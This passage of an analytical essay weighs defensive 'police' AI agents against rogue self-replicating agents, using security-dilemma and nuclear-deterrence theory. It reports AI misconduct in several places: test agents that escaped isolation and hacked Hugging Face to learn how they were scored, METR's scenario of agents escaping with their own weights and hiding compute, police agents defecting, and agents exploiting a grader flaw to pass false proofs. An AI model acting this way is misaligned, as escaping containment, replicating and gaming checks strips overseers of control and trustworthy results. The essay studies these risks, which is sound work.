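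Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reported the researchers' worry that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if copies were already running elsewhere. That would be true on the open Internet, but in the test Palisade could end the run on every machine at once.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test that was meant to run in isolation. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not replicators, but the incident shows what it takes to stop a large group of agents that has gone beyond its limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that starting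 on July 8, about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these joined the attack, and their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI says the break-in to Hugging Face's working systems happened on July 11–13. Hugging Face says the attack began on July 9, according to Fortune (2026). The companies may be counting from different events, since OpenAI's agents reached the Internet before they got into those systems.

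Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), the company wrote that its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had detected the compromise. Its staff then closed the flaws, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

At least part of the attack also stopped because many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. Activity on the message board fell sharply toward the end of July 13. METR does not know why the runs ended, so it is impossible to say how much Hugging Face's response shortened the attack, or whether someone at OpenAI had stopped them for an unrelated reason.

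OpenAI took longer to recognize its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on July 16, apparently to ask whether it was among the victims (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On July 19 it detected suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had found, learned that Hugging Face already had, and realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI took its first containment measures that day, nine days after the date it gives for the start of the break-in and a week after the break-in ended.

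OpenAI could have ended every run at any time with one decision, which is far better than even the constant-risk law assumes. On June 27, when a security alert led responders to an earlier run of the same test, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but it resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. A larger or faster police force would have added nothing to OpenAI's power to stop the agents, which OpenAI did not know it should use.

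Attribution was also a central concern in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. The Hugging Face case adds a practical reason for attribution, since nobody can ask a company to stop its agents without knowing which company is running them. If Hugging Face or a government had released hunters during those nine days, investigators would have had a second set of unidentified programs to trace.

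Hugging Face did use its own AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken. The company first tried commercial models, but safety filters that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

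That standing force is small and easy to accept. The analysis agents could read everything they needed because the company owned the logs, and its staff could rebuild any machine they liked. Welchia had to break into computers because its programmer did not own them. The same is true of Vermeer's hunters. Self-copying lets police onto machines they have no legitimate access to, so an owner willing to clean up has little need for it.

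### Agents that nobody could switch off

The hardest case is a rogue with no operator, on machines whose owners cannot or will not act. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR described such a case in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In their scenario, AI agents get loose with a copy of their own weights, earn money through fraud or other work, and use it to obtain more processors. They spread the processors over many hidden sites, so losing one does little harm to the rest. The researchers found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, and thought that competent agents could probably hide most of these sites.

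This analysis was theoretical and assumed abilities well beyond those of agents at the time. It is still the strongest argument for hunters, because the rogue would pay for much of its own hardware, where no innocent owner would notice an infection and clean it up. But the rogue would also depend on people who sell it processors, electricity and bandwidth. The majority can act through those sellers if it can identify the buyer, and hunters would face the same problem of finding sites that nobody has reported.

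Concern about a type of replicator that is easier to copy began in early 2026, after OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, suddenly became popular. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The language model an agent uses usually runs on a company's servers, so the agent can copy itself without copying the model's weights, which might fill a terabyte for a large model. It only has to rent another server, install OpenClaw and upload its text files, which takes about a second. An agent that spreads this way is called a personality self-replicator.

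Such an agent is easy to copy, but it needs a company to host it, a model to call and money to pay for both. Cutting off any one of these would stop it. Model providers have the most power over it as long as only a few companies sell models that can keep an agent going for weeks. They will lose some of that power as freely downloadable models improve, since an agent could switch to a copy that no company controls.

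Anyone could start defensive agents of this kind to act as an immune system, but they would lack the privileges that the body gives its immune cells. The body feeds those cells and lets them go almost anywhere, whereas a defensive agent would have to rent its server and pay its bills like any other. It would also spend part of its income on hunting, so a rogue of equal skill that spent everything on copying would outgrow it. The majority would therefore need a large police force at the start.

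Defensive agents might change as well. An agent can edit the files that define it each time it makes a copy, and versions that hunt less and copy more would tend to spread. Immune cells sometimes go wrong in a similar way, causing leukemia or lymphoma. Preventing the agents from copying themselves would avoid the danger but also remove the speed that made the idea attractive.

One possible remedy is to give each defensive agent a signed pass that identifies it to hosting companies and model providers and expires after a fixed time. This would give the police some of the privilege that immune cells have. But companies that can check a pass could also demand one from every agent that runs unattended, and refuse service to the rest. They would then do most of the policing themselves, without any defensive agents in circulation. It would be hard to tell which programs are unattended agents, though,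 because a rogue renting servers and opening accounts looks much like ordinary automated business, or like a farm of fake product reviewers.

If the companies removed only the agents that were easy to spot, they could make matters worse, because the survivors would be those best at hiding, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria behind. The companies would have to either remove nearly all the agents at once or keep removing them indefinitely.

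The campaign against Emotet, a criminal program that infected computers through email and let its operators install other malware, shows that police can remove a replicator almost completely without using software that copies itself. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet. Infected computers kept contacting those servers for instructions, so in April the police used the servers to send out a file that uninstalled it. But Emotet was spreading again before the end of the year. The police had reached the infected computers but not everyone who knew how to rebuild the network, and self-copying software on the same computers would not have reached those people either.

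## When does a police reserve look like preparation for conquest?

A police reserve gives its neighbors most reason to worry when attack is easier than defense and the same equipment can be used for both. The political scientist Robert Jervis used these two conditions in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why states that want only to keep what they have still arm against one another.

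Household security rarely creates a security dilemma, because window bars don't threaten the neighbors, but navies often create one. Before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

The offense-defense balance depends partly on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its neighbor spends on forces able to attack. If fifty cents is enough, the state can offset an extra 100 million dollars with 50 million, the neighbor may respond with 25 million, and the arms race soon ends. If it takes two dollars, each response is larger than the last. The balance also depends on timing. When whoever strikes first is likely to win, a state that expects war may attack even though it would prefer peace.

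Jervis thinks distinguishability matters even more, because a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly abolishes the dilemma, while an advantage for the defense only softens it. Peaceful states can then recognize one another by what they buy, and they are warned when another state starts buying equipment for conquest. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could draw the line, since a weapon looks offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are facing. Jervis accepts that many weapons defy classification, but he thinks some are clearly defensive, such as a fort, which can keep an enemy out but cannot move onto the enemy's land.

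The two conditions together produce four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can usually protect themselves without threatening others much |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed, so peaceful states must watch for warning signs | Doubly stable |

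According to Jervis, most of history resembles the world at the top right. Europe in 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders believed that attack was easier than defense. Trenches and machine guns had actually made defense easier, and Jervis argues that Europe would have been doubly stable with the same technology if its leaders had understood this. Mistaken beliefs about what a police reserve can do might be just as harmful.

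An ideal reserve would be strong against rogues and nearly useless against neighbors. Tools that work only on their owner's machines come close, but they can't stop rogues elsewhere. France had a similar problem after the First World War. It had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, but could do so only by attacking Germany from the west. A France capable of that was a danger to Germany even if Germany left those allies alone. A society that undertakes to remove rogues from its neighbors' territory poses much the same danger to them, even if they have no rogues.

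### What could an outsider observe?

Spare computing capacity is easy to find, but its purpose is hard to determine. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the data centers that train advanced AI cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. A neighbor could count the buildings and perhaps estimate from their heat how busy the machines are, but it could not see what the machines would run in an emergency. Processors that do a company's accounts in the morning could run police agents in the afternoon, and the same agents with different instructions could take over the neighbor's computers. Copies of the agents can also travel over networks, so nothing about the reserve confines it to home territory. Where breaking into machines is easier than protecting them, a computing reserve therefore creates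 conditions close to those of Jervis's doubly dangerous world.

Spare industry usually gives more warning, because building a factory takes time and satellites can photograph it. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how quickly the factory could switch products, which depends on its tools, designs and trained staff. They may also disagree about what the facility is for. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo predicted that a railway would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage if only Britain built one, and Russia a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but the memo still favored building because it would avoid the worst outcome. Jervis notes that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

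A facility is less alarming if it has an everyday use. Neighbors worry more about a railway with no commercial value, because only a military purpose can explain it. Similarly, a factory that stands idle waiting for rogue replicators looks more threatening than a busy one that could switch to making police robots. But the busy factory is harder to count as part of a reserve, so a treaty that limited reserves might not cover it.

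Armed force is easier to recognize, and states have long experience of judging it. Jervis's signs of a defensive force include fixed positions, short range, slow mobilization and soldiers, such as a citizen militia, who fight well only on their own soil. But nearly all of these would make police worse at catching rogues. A militia that took a month to assemble would have been too late in the earlier example, where the police had about eight and a half days to act. Jervis also regards weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive, yet police may need surprise against a rogue that can hide.

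Neighbors could instead ask whether the force is larger than its stated purpose requires. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more weapons for. That question is harder to put to the owner of a police reserve, because in the earlier model an extra 20 days of delay multiplied the force needed by about a thousand. A society that expects to respond late can honestly claim to need an enormous force, and a society planning conquest could make the same claim.

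### A two-party example

Suppose two societies each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a small police reserve or build a large one. If both keep small reserves, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one builds a large reserve, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both build large reserves, each gets 2.

Neither society wants to dominate the other, since building alone pays less than mutual restraint. They might still build out of fear. Let p be the probability that the other society stays small. On average, staying small is then worth

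4p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + 3p,

and building is worth

3p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 + p.

Staying small is better only if p is above 1/2. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will leave to chase a rabbit.

Rogues increase the amount of trust needed. Suppose a society with only a small reserve also expects to lose x to rogues. Staying small is now worth 1 + 3p − x, so it is the better choice only if p is above (1 + x)/2. If x is 0.5, each society must be more than 75 percent sure that the other will stay small. Once x reaches 1, building is at least as good as staying small even if the other society is certain to stay small.

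If x is between 1 and 2, both societies build and get 2 each, although each would have got more if both had stayed small. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by building, no matter what the other does. Jervis points out that cooperation can still make sense if the parties expect to face the same choice repeatedly. If x is above 2, both societies are better off with large reserves, and the only remaining danger is what they might later do with them.

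Jervis argues that fear of exploitation is the strongest driver of the dilemma, so a society that can survive a neighbor's betrayal needs less trust. Suppose a society that was alone in keeping a small reserve got a payoff of 1.5 instead of 1. Without rogues, it could then keep its reserve small if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that the other would do the same. But this resilience would not help once x reached 1, so the societies would also need a way to reduce their losses to rogues that takes fewer resources, such as habitat denial.

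Trust is harder to sustain among many parties. In the earlier network of a hundred agents, each restrained agent has ninety-eight others to worry about. If each of those has an independent 99 percent chance of staying small, the chance that they all do is only about 37 percent. If a single builder does as much harm as in the two-party case, that is too low to sustain trust even without rogues.

The example leaves out the protection that one society's police may give the other. If a neighbor's large reserve removed all the losses to rogues on both sides, p would have to be above 1/(2 − x). When x is 0.5, this lowers the threshold from three quarters to two thirds. The limit at x = 1 would remain, because neither society provides this protection when both stay small. A society that trusted its neighbor enough might prefer to rely on the neighbor's police instead of building its own.

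The example also assumes that each society chooses once and in secret. If building is slow and visible, each can start with a small reserve and respond only when the other begins to build. A reserve that takes months to assemble is therefore less threatening to a neighbor than one that takes minutes.

### Nuclear weapons that states could rebuild

The closest precedent worked out in detail is a world that has given up nuclear weapons. Every former nuclear power would keep some capacity to rebuild its bombs, because people would still know how to make them. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed using this capacity to keep the peace. Under his plan for "weaponless deterrence," states would abolish their nuclear weapons but stay ready to rebuild them within weeks. A state that cheated would gain only a short lead before its victims rearmed and could retaliate.

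In the 1990s, the political scientist Michael Mazarr developed a related idea, virtual nuclear arsenals. States would keep the components of their weapons unassembled, so nobody could launch one on impulse.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped create the theory of nuclear deterrence, was much less hopeful in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He wrote that Switzerland doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Likewise, a proper description of a state's nuclear power would include a schedule of how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less to make more after disarming.

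He expected "a nervous world" in which at least ten countries would be ready to rebuild nuclear weapons at a moment's notice. They would practice their plans and keep lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. Responsible governments would hide some bomb material and assume that others had too. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. At the first sign of a major war, they would all race to rearm. The winner might use its first few weapons to destroy its enemies' means of rebuilding, or threaten to do so unless they stopped and let inspectors in. Governments would do all of this in self-defense.

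Something similar happened with conventional armies in 1914. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes how railroads and army reserves combined into a mobilization system that was hard, and even dangerous, to stop (passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation*, 2026). A country took the same steps to prepare for war as to start one.

A defender of Schell's plan could reply that a small lead need not win the race. Suppose each side has twenty protected workshops, and the leader's first three bombs can destroy only three of the other side's. The other side still finishes its weapons, and the leader has started a nuclear war for a brief advantage. Both sides would therefore have less reason to strike first, much as they do today when missiles are hidden on submarines.

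Secrecy would help protect the workshops, but it conflicts with inspection. Schelling notes that inspecting stored warheads reveals their locations. He also criticizes plans to store warheads away from their missiles. An enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. Virtual arsenals have the same problem.

Schelling suggests that rivals in a crisis might agree to rebuild small arsenals together, under the inspections already in place for disarmament. The equivalent for rogue replicators would be for societies to expand their police forces together to an agreed size. This might be easier to arrange than joint nuclear rearmament, because the parties would have a common enemy. But an outbreak would also give everyone a legitimate reason to mobilize at once, and a society planning conquest could use it as cover.

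His preference for keeping some nuclear weapons is harder to apply to police. He could cite 63 years without their use in war, but there is no such record for large self-copying police forces kept permanently ready. His argument is a strong warning against a hair-trigger surge capacity, but it does not show that a large standing force would be safer.

Other countries have reacted very differently to states that could build nuclear weapons but have not done so. Japan has the skills and materials to make a bomb quickly. *Thomas Schelling on the impossibility of nuclear disarmament*, a 2014 post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid this latent capacity, which some people call the "Japan option." Other countries have tolerated Japan's capacity for decades, but the United States has used force against Iran's nuclear program, an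 action Hendrycks and Khoja cite as an example of preemption. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, claimed that its purpose was peaceful, and later built an arsenal.

Japan's capacity was at least as great as Iran's, so capacity alone cannot explain why the two met such different reactions. Japan is an American ally, and the United States promises to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary, so Japan has less reason to build its own. Its case is therefore weak evidence about a world in which everyone has disarmed. Argentina and Brazil are a more encouraging precedent. Both ran secret programs to enrich uranium, but in 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check each country's nuclear facilities, and neither has built a bomb.

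### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Under their proposal, if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

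MAIM challenges the premise that the capacity to contain rogues can also serve to expand. Disabling a data center takes far fewer resources than building one, and a disabled data center gives the saboteur nothing to grow with. But the threat of sabotage works best against large, visible projects. A rogue spread over thousands of hidden machines would be a much harder target, and if it cared only about growth, it might not respond to threats at all.

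States would also have to know which projects to threaten. Hendrycks and Khoja single out an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier limit if necessary. They also deny that deterrence requires precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test exactly where that threshold lies.

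A computing reserve for police might or might not break a limit on automated AI research. If police agents redesigned themselves without human help to keep up with an adaptable rogue, they would be doing such research, and a rival would have trouble telling why. Inspectors could settle the question only if they could check what a data center was doing without learning its secrets.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because abandoning the project would leave the state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down, and that the state's refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They add that the race to superintelligence would create a risk of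 mistaken attacks even if nobody adopted MAIM.

That is a reasonable defense, since frightened states could attack one another without a doctrine. Still, MAIM would encourage every major power to prepare attacks on its rivals' computers in peacetime, and the rivals could not be sure that those preparations were only for stopping a dangerous AI project.

MAIM also discourages states from heavily protecting their AI projects, because rivals might see this as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes combining resilience, mutual restraint and assurance. Jervis's theory partly supports both sides. He thinks a state that can survive betrayal doesn't have to react immediately, which favors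 resilience. But he also explains that when peace depends on mutual vulnerability, a shield over one side's cities is alarming because it could free that side to attack.

A majority that fears rogues has a stronger case for resilience. If a rival state can easily disable a data center, a rogue may find it easy too, and the majority's police agents might be running there.

Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is that states would struggle to identify who had attacked them. Wildeford makes his wider case in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could identify the saboteur. That may be true, but a state whose data centers suddenly fail still has to decide whom to blame.

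### Whom would officials blame?

American players faced this decision in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the first round, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide and taking control of factories.

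Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses.

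A wrong guess could therefore turn a rogue outbreak into a conflict between the governments that most needed to work together. The exercise cannot show how likely this is, because nobody played the Chinese government, which would have had to interpret the American mobilization just as the Americans had to interpret the cyberattack.

The players looked for steps that would be worth taking no matter who was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Much of this is habitat denial on a country's own territory, which should worry its neighbors less than a force that can cross borders.

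Once they knew they faced a rogue AI, however, players in all four runs also wanted a way to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer warned that other nuclear powers could mistake the use of such weapons for a first strike. Players also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, so the two governments could coordinate a response.

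Some of the players' concerns were domestic. Two groups discussed how building shutdown switches into large numbers of networked products could threaten security and civil rights. Two groups also could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

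## Does holding the capacity wear down restraint from within?

A police force could harm the majority even if no neighbor ever feared it. Some of the police might turn rogue. Even loyal police might gain a growing share of the majority's machines and decisions, because they alone have permission to copy themselves freely. Powers that members grant during an outbreak might stay in force after it. Ordinary members who see rule-breakers win might stop observing their own limits. A measure against one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, a larger police force is better at stopping rule-breakers from winning, but it has more units that could turn rogue.

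### Police that turn rogue

Let p be the probability that a given police unit defects during a campaign. If units defect independently of one another, the chance that at least one of N units defects is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose p is one in a million. In the earlier model, containment took 3,550 units after a 20-day response delay, and a force of that size has about a 0.35 percent chance of producing at least one defector. After a 40-day delay, it took 3.63 million units, and the chance rises to about 97 percent. If p is instead each unit's risk per day, 3,550 units kept ready for a year have about a 73 percent chance of producing at least one defector, which is a reason to prefer surge capacity to a standing force.

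The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption that would be hard to check. The majority would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true figure was no higher, and the tests would have to resemble real police work. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave AI agents government posts in a simulation and scored their rule-breaking and abuse of authority. They concluded that developers should establish an agent's integrity before deployment instead of assuming it afterwards.

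The assumption of independence is even weaker. Police that are copies of one model share weights, so whatever makes one defect is likely to make others defect too. For a given p, this lowers the chance that at least one unit defects but raises the chance that many do. In the extreme case, either all 3.63 million units defect or none does, and the chance of any defection falls from 97 percent to one in a million. The average number of defectors is about 3.6 either way, but the one-in-a-million chance is now of every unit defecting at once, whereas the chance of even twenty independent units defecting is only about two in a billion.

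That is a bad trade for the majority. A lone defector is a new rogue with no head start, and the thousands of police nearby can probably remove it. If every unit defects, the rogue population is as large as the police force was, and no police are left to respond.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes two ways this could happen without any long-held plan to rebel. A bad idea might spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, might set off the same failure in all the agents that use it. He considers such failures less risky than a conspiracy, but thinks AI companies underestimate them.

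Human governments have long faced the problem of disloyal guardians. Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asks how a military can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it and still subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reject the usual assumption that a graver threat makes this harder by requiring a stronger army. They argue that a general who seizes power must then face the same enemy himself.

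In their model, a general who stays loyal keeps a benefit b if he defeats the enemy. If he attempts a coup, he pays a cost c and has to win twice, against the ruler and then against the enemy, to gain a prize worth 1. Let a be his chance of beating the ruler and q his chance of beating the enemy. The coup is worth attempting only if

q · (a − b) > c.

Suppose the general's forces are three times as strong as the ruler's own defenses. The model sets each side's chance of winning in proportion to its strength, so a is 0.75. Let b be 0.5 and c be 0.1. If the enemy is one third as strong as the general's forces, q is also 0.75, the left side is about 0.19, and the general rebels. If the enemy is three times as strong, q is 0.25, the left side is about 0.06, and he stays loyal.

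Rulers who know how serious the threat is can therefore fund the army without losing control of it. But a ruler who prepares for a large threat without knowing its true size may give a general enough strength to rebel, and the general will rebel if he has learned that the threat is small. Police who hunt rogues would normally be the first to know how many are left, so the riskiest moment may come when they have nearly won and the members who fund them don't yet know it. The model is less reassuring about defectors that could join the enemy, because its general has to fight the enemy whether or not he rebels. It is also of little help with an agent that values growth so much that it would accept very poor odds.

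### Police that cheat a little

Police can also stay loyal to the majority while breaking its rules for their own benefit. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, modeled a population whose members either cooperate or cheat, and either punish cheats or leave the punishing to others. Of the four resulting types, those that do better than average become more common.

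Punishing others is a burden, so honest punishers tend to lose out to members who cooperate but never punish. An earlier model by Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that punishers can persist if they are punished only lightly for their own cheating. Their gains from cheating then make up for the burden of punishing, and they keep the rest of the population honest. The later model adds a very small reward from cooperators to punishers, which could be money or just higher status. The population can then settle into one of three stable states. In one, everybody cheats. In the corrupt state, cheating punishers survive, perhaps with honest members to exploit. In the third, which the researchers call righteousness, nearly everyone both cooperates and punishes.

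The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. A population in which almost everyone cooperates and nobody punishes becomes either cheating or corrupt, never directly righteous. It can escape corruption if punishments suddenly become harsh and roughly equal for police and everyone else. Punishing corrupt police much more severely than other cheats works less well. A righteous population stays righteous even if police get somewhat lighter penalties, as long as every penalty still exceeds what a cheat gains.

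This is good news for a restrained majority, but only if its members share the policing. In the righteous state, most members both keep the rules and enforce them, and there is no separate police force. But once cheating has disappeared, members who stop paying the police lose nothing by it, so they can become common by chance, and without the payments the population is open to corruption again. A majority that had gone years without an outbreak might cut its police for the same reason.

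Insects are a close comparison because they police reproduction. Among *Diacamma* ants in Japan, workers with inactive ovaries attack nestmates whose ovaries have developed. In the tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, queens and workers that themselves cheat do most of the punishing. People show both patterns. In the *Justine Effect* experiment, where players contributed to a common fund, 68 of 118 always punished fairly. The others contributed less on average, and 15 players at least once punished whoever had given the most.

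The model isn't conclusive evidence of how police replicators would behave, because its cheats only take a little extra in each encounter and can always be punished. A police replicator that broke its copying limit could soon make too many copies of itself to punish.

### Police that grow and the garrison state

Police can gain power without breaking any rule. In the earlier example of police that double every day, 100 units became about 133,000 in a little over ten days. If the rest of the majority has a million members, the police have grown from 0.01 percent of the population to about 12 percent, with a similar share of the machines and electricity. Members could order them to shrink again, but the police would have a good case for keeping a tenth of the enlarged force as a precaution, because even that tenth could clear a rogue of 10,240 copies in under a day without growing at all. The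 police would also be the experts whom members consulted about the decision.

Alexander Hamilton made a political version of this argument in *The Federalist 8* (1787), when he urged Americans to accept a federal constitution. Where danger is constant, he wrote, the continual need for soldiers makes them more important and citizens less so. People whose rights the army often infringes gradually lose their sense of those rights, and come to see soldiers first as protectors, then as superiors, and finally as masters. He added that war strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense. Britain had escaped this, he argued, because the sea and its navy protected it, so it needed only a small army at home, which could help put down a riot but was too weak to oppress a united people.

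The political scientist Harold Lasswell feared that modern technology would make things worse. *The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941) describes a world in which "specialists on violence" are the most powerful group. They would learn to manage factories and public opinion, because every part of a modern economy contributes to fighting strength. Air raids would put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, which would give the rulers a reason to direct everyone's work. Plebiscites that allow only a show of unanimity would replace elections. Lasswell thought this future probable but not inevitable.

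The United States was heavily armed for the next half century, and many people believe it became something like a garrison state. Friedberg calls this view incomplete in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). He studied how the government obtained money, recruits, weapons, military research and supporting industries between 1945 and about 1961. The government grew a great deal, but in each area it passed over a serious alternative that would have demanded more of society and given the state more power.

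Friedberg gives two main reasons. The separation of powers made it hard to build anything highly centralized, and Americans were deeply suspicious of a strong state. That suspicion also restrained senior officials, some of whom resisted the growth of their own government. A rival explanation is that nuclear weapons let even a weak state build a formidable force. Friedberg replies that influential people had proposed much more demanding ways to prepare for nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, built a far more intrusive state.

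This is strong evidence that a large armed force doesn't have to destroy the restraint of the society that keeps it. But it comes from only one country, and Friedberg chose one whose suspicion of state power was much older than its large army. He also says that he sees the outcome of the Cold War as proof of the American system's virtues.

The American case is less reassuring for a majority that polices replicators, for two reasons. American forces mostly faced foreign threats, while Hamilton worried about soldiers always at work among the citizens. Police that search members' own machines for rogues are much closer to the case he feared. The American state also needed Congress to vote the taxes and approve the draft before it could grow, and every request gave opponents a chance to refuse. Police that copy themselves need no recruits, and if they control their own machines, they may not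 need to ask for anything. Friedberg's restraints would then do little unless somebody else controlled the supply of machines (possible ways to arrange this come later).

### Emergencies that don't end

The great powers had often given soldiers enormous authority in a crisis, but Lasswell thought this temporary authority lacked the permanence and acceptance that a garrison state needs. The danger therefore depends on whether an emergency ends clearly enough for people to take that authority back.

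A war usually ends with a surrender, but nobody can surrender on behalf of a scattered population of programs. If rogues double every two days, one overlooked copy could grow back to 10,240 in about 27 days. The majority might sensibly decide to keep the emergency powers until 30 days had passed without a sighting. How long that takes depends on how often somebody reports a rogue, including false alarms. If reports arrive at random at an average rate of one every m days, the average wait for a clear 30 days is

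m · (e^(30/m) − 1).

With one report a month on average, the wait is about 52 days. With one every ten days it is about 191 days, and with one every five days it is about five and a half years. A modest number of small incidents can therefore make a rule that looks strictly temporary nearly permanent, even though none of them would have justified emergency powers by itself.

The police would probably write most of the reports. They could prolong their powers without inventing any, just by reporting every doubtful case, as conscientious police should. If the powers lasted for years, newer members would never have known anything else, and so would accept them in a way that Lasswell thought people did not accept temporary authority.

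Ending the powers on a fixed date would avoid this, but it could disband the police while rogues were still at large. The majority would have to choose which mistake to risk.

### Members who see rule-breakers win

The remaining danger involves members who have no special powers. Google DeepMind observed it by accident in 2026 in a group of 100 agents, all running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Clark, a co-founder of Google's competitor Anthropic, summarizes the study in issue 472 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

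The agents had 71 mathematical problems to solve, and their instructions forbade cheating. They could exchange messages, and a shared library published every solution that the automatic grader accepted. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs through. The others learned the trick from the library, and in the next 27 minutes the group used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved.

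Nine percent of the agents used the trick without hesitating, and another 5 percent held back at first but then joined in. Another 24 percent were whistleblowers, who refused to cheat and raised the alarm. The problems ran out so quickly that the other 62 percent never noticed the trick, so their behavior isn't evidence of restraint. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 cheated.

The five that changed their minds had reasons that a restrained replicator might share. Some saw false proofs pass the grader and decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Each solved problem also left the common pool, so honest agents wasted their effort when cheats claimed the problems they were working on. A rogue that seizes machines before restrained agents can use them would put those agents under similar pressure.

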